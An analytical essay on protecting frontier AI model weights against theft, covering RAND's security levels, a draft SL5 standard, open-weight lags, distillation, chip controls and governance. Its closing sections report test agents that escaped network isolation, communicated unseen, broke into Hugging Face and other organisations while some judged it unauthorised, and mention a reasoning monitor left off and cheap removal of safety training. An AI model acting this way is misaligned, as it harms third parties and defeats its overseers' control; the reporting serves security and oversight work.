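RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level on RAND's scale is the protection a company needs against one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical defences |
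|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software updates, ordinary access rules |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Multi-factor login, encrypted storage |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, interfaces that can't copy weights, checks on insiders |
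| SL4 | Leading states' agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Encryption while chips use the weights, strict limits on outgoing data, close checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, specialised hardware, government-grade buildings and vetting |

The levels are unevenly spaced. An attacker at the top of the scale has a thousand times the budget of one at SL3, plus communications networks and secret access that a state may have built up over decades.

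RAND's researchers listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar computer intrusions: running unauthorised code, misusing stolen logins, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical break-ins, tampering through suppliers, and recruiting or blackmailing staff. Strong protection against one category does little against the others.

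The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, and counted any step that brought the attacker closer to the weights as a success. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level at which attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company has to defend against those eight to stop states, but not if it is worried only about criminals.

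A state can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The experts agreed much less about the two strongest classes than about the others, and RAND thought its scores might be too low, because most advanced state operations never become public. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore less certain than those for SL3.

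### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the companies' warnings about risk and their spending on cybersecurity. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it.

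Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact grade, which could be too harsh or too generous. An outsider may not see a limit on outgoing data or a well-run programme for detecting disloyal staff, but may also miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

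The objection does much less to cast doubt on the finding that a capable state could get in, because Anthropic had already acknowledged this in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the 186-page document, notes that the company designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic treats two groups as out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. (Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, which is a level on its own scale and not the same as RAND's SL3.)

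Anthropic's report lists ten security controls. Some are standard at frontier companies, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights, and others are less common, such as making staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protection is. There is even less evidence on OpenAI, since Faisal cites no similar admission from the company.

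Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and it expects attackers' abilities to improve faster than defences. It also thinks that as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, people who can no longer misuse the model through its normal interface will have more reason to steal it.

An incident in April 2026 suggests that suppliers are a weak point, even against attackers far less capable than a state. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody reached the weights.

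### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put full SL5 protections into effect within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 the group published its first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from security staff at frontier companies. The draft contains 43 controls, or specific safeguards, in ten families such as access control and personnel security.

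The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues prioritized buildings, hardware and staff because companies cannot add these quickly in an emergency. A company would also need most of the controls in existing government standards for high-security systems.

The buildings resemble the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, usually no windows, and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what the equipment is doing. Double doors let in only one authorised person at a time. The rules forbid wireless devices, so all equipment inside uses cables.

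The hardware has to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around the AI chip. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it only internally. Current chips don't fully do this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while manufacturers are still designing the chips.

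For staff, the draft proposes five levels of vetting and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues think this is the strongest substitute for government clearances that a private company can manage. They aren't sure it is enough against a state that recruits or plants employees, so the government might have to take part.

The whole company would work on a network with no outside connection. "Weight enclaves" within that network would hold the most sensitive models and run only code the company had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep an intruder from copying the weights quickly, even if every other defence failed. Other research, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves, could continue elsewhere on the isolated network.

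Several parts of this plan depend on unsolved problems. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a capable attacker has poisoned, so the draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area, screen it and fund research on better detection. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. The SL5 Task Force lists another open question, whether suitable AI chips will arrive in time. According to MATS, an AI safety training programme, the group has begun building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies, which should reveal some of the practical difficulties. The group could still easily miss its target of 2028 or 2029.

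### If capable models arrive first

The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company's models would be unusually valuable to a rival state, and the company might make more money by using them internally than by selling access to them. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

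If this happens in January 2027 and SL5 becomes available between January 2028 and December 2029, the most valuable models will go without that protection for one to three years. The gap could last three and a half years if companies wait until the end of 2029 to start the six-month changeover.

The length of the gap matters because the risk accumulates. If a determined state had a 20% chance each year of stealing a model protected below SL5, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 20% over one year to 54% over three and a half. The 20% is invented, but at any constant yearly risk, reaching SL5 sooner lowers the chance of theft.

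Anthropic's plans also point to a gap. The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, several months after the earliest date it gives for automated research. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, but it had focused mostly on the computing environment and postponed the matching physical protections. It planned to start running finished models in isolated environments soon.

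It makes sense for a company to run models on isolated systems before it tries to train them there. Inference needs fewer people and less contact with the outside world, so the company can protect a finished model while it is still working out how to train the next one securely. But the training systems also hold copies of the weights, and an attacker will look for the least protected copy.

A company may also find it hard to tell when it needs SL5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August 2026, Anthropic had a more capable internal model that it did not plan to release. The company had become less confident in its assessment of the risks because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If companies wait for clear proof that a model could automate research, the proof may come after the model has spent months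 on systems that a state could penetrate.

Developers could also close the gap by delaying their models. In November, Anthropic announced a pretraining delay of at least six weeks, partly to secure its weights. The shortest gap in the example is more than eight times as long, and a company that waited that long alone would probably lose its lead. The realistic goal for the next year or two is therefore better protection below SL5. This would make theft harder and keep out many weaker attackers, but it would not reliably stop a top-priority operation by China or Russia.

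### What strict security costs

How much strict security hinders a company depends mainly on what the company needs to do with the weights. At the earlier example's limit of 10 megabits a second on outgoing data, a thief would need more than two weeks to copy 2 terabytes of weights. The same connection could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes per token, which is enough to serve a great many users.

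Such a limit is much harder to keep when training is spread across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates, and an uncompressed update can be as large as the model. To send a 2-terabyte update once a day, the company would need a connection of about 185 megabits a second, which would also let a thief copy the whole model in a day. Compression reduces the bandwidth the company needs, but any connection that carries large updates is attractive to an intruder. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each enclave in one building and have staff carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They concede that this might make training across distant sites infeasible or require it to work very differently.

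Researchers also could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, which many of them do to track down faults or examine a model's internal calculations. The rules on physical access are even more demanding. Staff may reach the isolated network only from secure areas, and only people with the highest level of vetting may enter those areas unescorted. If companies followed this literally, every researcher on the network would need either that vetting or a constant escort. A large company would probably have to clear hundreds of people or keep much of its research off the network.

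It is still unclear how much these security measures slow research. Anthropic built its prototypes partly to measure lost productivity, but its roadmap gives no figure. How much security companies should adopt depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, as the earlier calculation weighing slowdown against theft showed.

Security projects also compete for engineers. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its prototype work by four and a half months so that the same people could concentrate on ordinary hardening, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. That may well have been right for 2026, but to reach SL5, companies need to start the longest projects first. A company under pressure will tend to fix current weaknesses and put off the secure building.

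Companies have less financial incentive to add security as their security gets stronger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while most of the benefit goes to society instead of the company. It concludes that private companies cannot reach SL5 without the government, because only the government can provide some of the necessary counterintelligence support and secure locations. Common rules would keep a company that pays for this security from falling behind its American competitors, but it could still fall behind foreign ones.

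### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Most large software systems contain undiscovered flaws, and AI models have become very good at finding them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

Attackers already benefit from such skills. In a September report on the misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual criminals. The company found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable, its most capable models, so attackers had made these gains with weaker ones.

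This development undermines RAND's scale, which classifies attackers by their numbers and budgets. With AI, a group of ten people may be able to do what once took a hundred. Defences that met SL3 in 2024 might then fail against the criminals they were supposed to stop, even if the company's systems haven't changed.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimated that attackers can now work out how to exploit a new flaw in hours instead of months, so companies also need to fix flaws faster. In 2022, a company that took 30 days to install a fix after a flaw was discovered would typically have finished more than eight months before an attack was ready. Now it would be exposed for almost the whole 30 days. To be as safe as before, it would have to install fixes within hours, which is difficult for systems that must keep running.

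Defenders have some advantages, though. A frontier developer can use its strongest model to search its code for flaws before anyone outside has access to that model, and it can read all of the source code, which most attackers can't. AI can also test other protections. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with human participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. The filters don't protect weights, but the experiment suggests that a developer can find holes in its defences much faster than before.

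In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter about growing cyber threats from AI (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026). They were hopeful about defence if companies acted quickly. They described a "defenders' window" in which companies can repair weaknesses that have built up for years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

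Protecting model weights may limit attackers only for a short time. Fortune (2026) reported research by the security company AISLE suggesting that smaller, openly available models could already find several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as discoveries by Mythos. If so, a developer gains less from keeping its best model private, because attackers can do much of the same work without it.

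AI has also begun to threaten encryption, on which much of the SL5 plan depends. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The agency said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. A spy could record an encrypted transfer of weights between two sites for the same purpose. The risk is lower for weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model loses much of its value within a year or two, but companies would still need to replace vulnerable encryption before relying on encryption for SL5.

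AI probably helps those trying to steal model weights more than it helps defenders at first, since attackers can use a new flaw immediately while defenders must repair every affected system. A company that keeps up with its repairs could later benefit more than its attackers, at least in software security. Better code does little against bribed engineers or suppliers who tamper with shipments, and states are especially good at arranging both. AI could therefore help companies reach SL3 sooner without bringing SL5 much closer.

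### Who would make companies comply

A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The ones that worked had a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, penalties and a way to check compliance. Where any of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their security.

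The study compared four ways to apply these lessons to AI.

| Approach | Who takes part | Main penalty | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines or suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Conditions for federal use | Developers that want government business | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
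| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that volunteer | None | Low | Low | Very low |

Government standards would need a new law and a new institute within the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models and submit security plans, and officials would inspect their sites and try to break in. Mitch and colleagues thought this approach was the most likely to produce defences against states. It would also be the most expensive for companies and probably the slowest to start.

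The White House's budget office could introduce conditions for federal use through its rules on government purchasing, without waiting for Congress. But if the conditions were too strict, developers might give up their government contracts. Unless the conditions also covered unreleased research models, a company could protect those poorly while protecting the models it sells to the government well.

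Industry certification would draw on engineers who know which measures are practical, and companies might follow rules more willingly if they had helped write them. But the same companies would have a reason to keep the standard low. Mitch and colleagues expected the threat of reputational damage to be a weak incentive. The December reviews will test that prediction, since OpenAI and Anthropic have now had bad publicity about their security without any legal penalty.

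The argument over those reviews is a good reason to prefer a system with inspections. RAND graded the companies from outside, Anthropic disputed the result, and the public version of Anthropic's own report omits most of its caveats. An inspector with a legal right of access could settle the disagreement and give the company a confidential list of faults to fix.

No system can enforce SL5 yet, because companies can't buy all the hardware it requires. A law could instead require companies to reach SL3 soon and SL4 by a fixed date, and to start early on the parts of SL5 that take a long time, such as secure sites and chip designs. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to each company's level of risk and its capacity, which would spare small developers most of the cost.

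The government can begin with voluntary help while Congress debates a law. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing intelligence about attackers and giving developers more access to government vetting programmes and test attacks. This would address the weakness in vetting that Thiergart and colleagues doubted private companies could fix alone, but only at companies that choose to take part.

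## How much weight security gains when methods leak and open models follow

Securing a model's weights prevents only the harm that a thief would need those weights to do. Stealing the weights of a released model currently gives the thief an advantage for about two to ten months, until open-weight models with similar abilities appear. The advantage can last much longer if the developer never releases the model.

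Without stealing weights, someone who wants similar abilities can wait for an open-weight model, distil a closed one by training on its answers, or learn the developer's methods and train a model from scratch. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that stolen weights can be used at once, without further research, while stolen methods can improve every later model, but only for someone who has the chips, data and engineers to apply them.

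### Waiting for an open-weight model

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) compares major open-weight releases with the closed models that first reached the same score on a broad capability index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the release of the closed model it matched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, 175 days after the first closed model with the same score.

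Other tests give longer delays. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Barry used a broader index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

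| Source | Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Broad index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Broad index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| Barry | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

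Epoch AI's four-month figure is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch AI also suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would explain why the lag is longer on private ones. The lag in a dangerous ability that no public benchmark covers is therefore probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

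If an open model matches a closed one m months after the closed model's release, a thief who steals the weights on release day gains at most about m months over someone who waits. A theft before release gains more. If the developer uses the model privately for p months before releasing it, and the theft happens s months after the developer finishes it, then

thief's head start = p + m − s

Suppose a developer uses a model privately for two months before releasing it, and an open model matches it two months after release. A thief who copies the weights on the first day gets a four-month lead over everyone who waits for the open model. The lead shrinks to one month if the theft happens three months later.

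Security still brings a new benefit each time developers make a new model. A state that can steal each one stays level with the leader instead of waiting for open models and staying m months behind. That lag matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Closed models had been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones could. If closed models improved twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3.

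### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation does not require a break-in, because it works by asking the model questions and collecting the answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory warning about Chinese distillation campaigns. According to the agencies, six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

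The companies allegedly got around American developers' restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. They also checked whether developers were deliberately giving them worse answers. The agencies recommended that developers give suspected distillers worse answers, watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and share information with each other.

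The agencies described distillation as the "core" of these companies' strategy. That is hard to believe of the whole training process, because even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set. It is more plausible for post-training, which needs much less data. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around 9 June, and the US government published tests of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Moonshot would have had at most about six weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them.

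Some of the advisory's dates conflict. It says DeepSeek distilled other companies' models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the models it lists include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have confused the original R1 and V3 with later versions, since DeepSeek kept updating both. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander". The agencies are probably right that large-scale distillation took place, but the advisory is less reliable on which company distilled which models and when.

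Weight security does almost nothing to stop distillation, because distillation uses the model's answers, which the developer sells. Under the limit on outgoing data in the earlier example, copying the weights out would take a thief more than two weeks, but a billion tokens of answers would get through in about an hour.

A distilled model is only a partial copy. According to the April memo, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, such models appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". The distiller has to train its own model first, and can copy only abilities that the developer lets customers use. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the developer's filters normally block.

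### Research secrets are harder to guard than files

Epoch AI's data give an idea of how quickly rivals can learn to match a frontier model with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and that xAI used 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, about 86 times as much. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of the difference comes from better methods, distillation or waste at xAI. Even so, Moonshot did not need Grok 4's weights, or anything close to its training compute, to catch up.

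A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Even some of the most valuable methods can be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. Participants in RAND's study pointed out that a rival could have learned the main idea behind the transformer, the design most language models use, from an overheard phone call.

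Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack methods in the nine categories RAND used in its earlier study of model weights. Six of the methods are new, including getting an employee to talk, recruiting a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts were most worried about people. They thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

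The study proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights.

| Level | Examples of added protection for methods | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices, macros off by default | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing secrets only with teams that need them, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
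| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, soundproofed rooms, strict travel rules, no outside AI coding assistants | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Cleared staff, no remote work, nobody in more than one of the most secret compartments, on-site living quarters | Severe |

A compartment is a group of secrets that only certain employees may see, so that one spy or careless employee cannot give away everything. Compartments are awkward for AI research because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. Experts with a background in intelligence work mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some cybersecurity experts doubted they were worth the money.

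These levels come on top of weight security, partly because a thief can work out some of a developer's methods from the weights. But a company doesn't have to protect both equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights against routine state operations and its methods only against opportunistic professionals. This resembles the position Brundage reached in 2025, and it makes sense if strict secrecy has greater drawbacks and achieves less for methods than for weights.

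The choice also depends on what a rival lacks. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's chips and is a year behind in methods, and a year of research makes training three times as efficient. The country can do a thirtieth as much effective training as the leader. Stealing the methods would raise that to a tenth for its next model. Stealing the weights would give it today's best model immediately but would help it much less in building the next one.

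### When a few months matter

A few months' delay can matter a lot if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model finds thousands of flaws in widely used software, and software makers with access to it fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. A thief who gets the model on the first day can exploit all of them. Attackers who have to wait two months for an open model can exploit half, and those who wait six months can exploit only an eighth. AISI has warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

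Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in reliability. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models NIST had tested succeeded in six and seven. At these rates, an attacker would need 29 attempts with Kimi K3 for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, but only three with the best closed model. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, 28 failed attempts would probably attract attention, so a stolen frontier model could be worth much more to an attacker than the open one.

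The limit of m months also assumes that open releases continue. Meta, long the best-known supporter of open-weight models, released its first closed one, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that other developers filled the gap. Mozilla noted that by September a major American company had returned to open weights and the US government had debated a ban but decided against it. Much of the supply still comes from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their best models for commercial reasons or on their government's orders. Someone who had planned to wait for an open model might then wait for years, which would make stolen weights that much more valuable.

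Unreleased models may already be an exception. Rivals cannot distill a model without querying it, and outsiders cannot query a model that has no customers. If distillation has accounted for much of the catching up, rivals will take longer to match a model that stays private. The measured lags are little help in estimating how much longer, because they cover only closed models that the public could use. In August 2026, Anthropic had a model that it did not plan to release. Strong protection for the weights of such a model could delay rivals by much more than two months, as long as its methods don't leak.

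### Chips for a stolen model

A thief also needs chips, and the number depends on what the thief is trying to do. Sixteen of Nvidia's B200 chips, or two ordinary servers' worth, can hold the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example and leave about a terabyte of working memory. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would halve the space they need, usually with a small loss of quality.

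Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each chip runs at a tenth of its training speed because generating text is less efficient than training. Each chip then produces about 200 tokens a second, enough to run four copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

| Chips | Copies at work | Time to generate a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 3.6 days |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 83 minutes |
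| 100,000 | 400,000 | 50 seconds |

NIST allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt to attack its simulated network, so a billion tokens would be enough for ten attempts. A criminal group with 16 chips could make all ten attempts in less than a week. Chip controls cannot realistically prevent this, because 16 chips are easy to smuggle or rent.

Export controls do much more against uses that need many copies, such as attacking thousands of organisations at once or automating AI research. If they leave a state with 10,000 available chips instead of 100,000, it can run 40,000 copies instead of 400,000. The state would also have to take those chips from other work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so few chips are likely to be idle. A government can still requisition chips from its own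 companies if it considers the stolen model important enough, but it cannot quickly create more.

The protection weakens over time. A thief with the full weights can distil them into a smaller model without interference from the developer, then run more copies on the same chips. Thieves can also get around export controls by renting chips, unless cloud providers check their customers well.

Unlike weight security, chip controls work equally well against stolen models and downloaded ones, because they limit how much anyone can do with a model, however they obtained it. This is a good reason to keep funding chip tracking even if companies are bad at protecting their weights, and especially if open models stay only a few months behind.

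### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights think putting secrecy and monitoring first is dangerous. If only a few companies may hold the best models, and only they and the government know how those models work, everyone else has to trust them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Someone can breach or misuse a closed model, or it can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

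In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open-weight models. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. The published list also includes Google but not Anthropic. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on other companies' models, so they would profit from more open releases, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

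Supporters of open weights have a strong argument about defence. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the people who protect hospitals and small businesses need comparable models to find weaknesses first. A closed model's developer may refuse their requests because harmless security work looks like an attack, or may not serve their country. With open weights, defenders can run the model on their own computers, adapt it and keep confidential data in-house.

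Outside researchers benefit too, because having the weights lets them examine a model's internal calculations and repeat each other's experiments without asking a company for permission. Open models also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market.

The main reply is that nobody can take back a release. In its letter, Microsoft concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that safety tests lose much of their value because anyone can alter the model after it has passed them.

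Removing the safeguards has been cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, and another that needed only about 100 training examples. Both experiments are several years old, and newer models may resist better. Other researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service, but a developer can detect that and cut off the customer. These experiments also support the other side to some extent, since most were possible only because Meta had published Llama 2's weights.

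The two sides disagree more about the few most dangerous models than about ordinary ones. Toh and Jain would keep small educational models fully open and many research models fairly open, and would withhold only the weights of frontier models. In 2024, a US government review found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended watching for signs that this had changed. The case for delaying release is now convincing for a model that can find flaws in most of the world's software, because its developer can still publish the weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

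A delay would meet some of the advocates' objections if defenders and outside researchers got supervised access in the meantime. The advocates would still have good reason to be suspicious, since a developer that chooses who gets early access can favour its friends and keep postponing the release. Toh and Jain want an independent body to set the conditions of access instead. That body would have to work quickly, because an open model with the same abilities might arrive within two months.

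## Whether thieves or the developer's own models are the earlier danger

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had attacked other organisations over the internet. No theft of a current leading model's weights is publicly known. Developers' own models are therefore the earlier danger on the public record, but that record would look much the same if thieves had stolen weights unnoticed.

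### Two ways a catastrophe could begin

A criminal group or a rival state could steal a copy of a capable model and use it without safeguards, perhaps to attack computer networks, even if the developer had been careful in every other respect. A model could also cause harm while the developer still has the only copy. The developer might lose control of the model, which then does harm that nobody asked for, or the developer's leaders might use it recklessly, for example to build a successor they don't understand.

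| Measure | Someone steals the model | The developer loses control | The developer is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Prevents or delays the theft | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself out | Hardly helps |
| Training-run transparency | Shows outsiders how well the company guards the model | Can reveal warning signs before serious harm | Lets outsiders object, or intervene if they have the power |
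| Compute monitoring | Helps limit how many copies the thief can run | Shows that a large model exists | Can reveal an undeclared training run |

People who expect theft have good reason to start with weight security. Those who worry more about the developer should start with transparency, because the first signs of trouble usually come from the company's staff and records. Compute monitoring helps somewhat in every case, but chip records don't show what a model is doing. Developers track that with separate systems that read the model's actions and written reasoning.

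### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs in May and June for research models that the company did not plan to release. Many copies of a model, called agents, worked on separate tasks. OpenAI had given many of them no internet access and no way to communicate, but they found ways to get online and communicate anyway. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know about the agents' messages or grasp their significance. Staff rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing.

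The tests measured how well the models could break into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that kept trying to solve them caused most of the trouble. These agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and by 19 July they also controlled one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued, while a few refused to take part.

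Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company could not identify the model or its operator. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July. For five days, the public could not tell whether the attack was a developer's accident or the deliberate work of criminals.

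The investigation also supports one argument for open weights. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking, so it used an open-weight model instead.

A legal duty to report incidents might not have helped in May, because the people who saw the warning signs did not get them to the people who could act. OpenAI had a system that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. An outside evaluator could have asked why the tests lacked this protection.

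### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

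In July, Anthropic thought that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but in a later assessment it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

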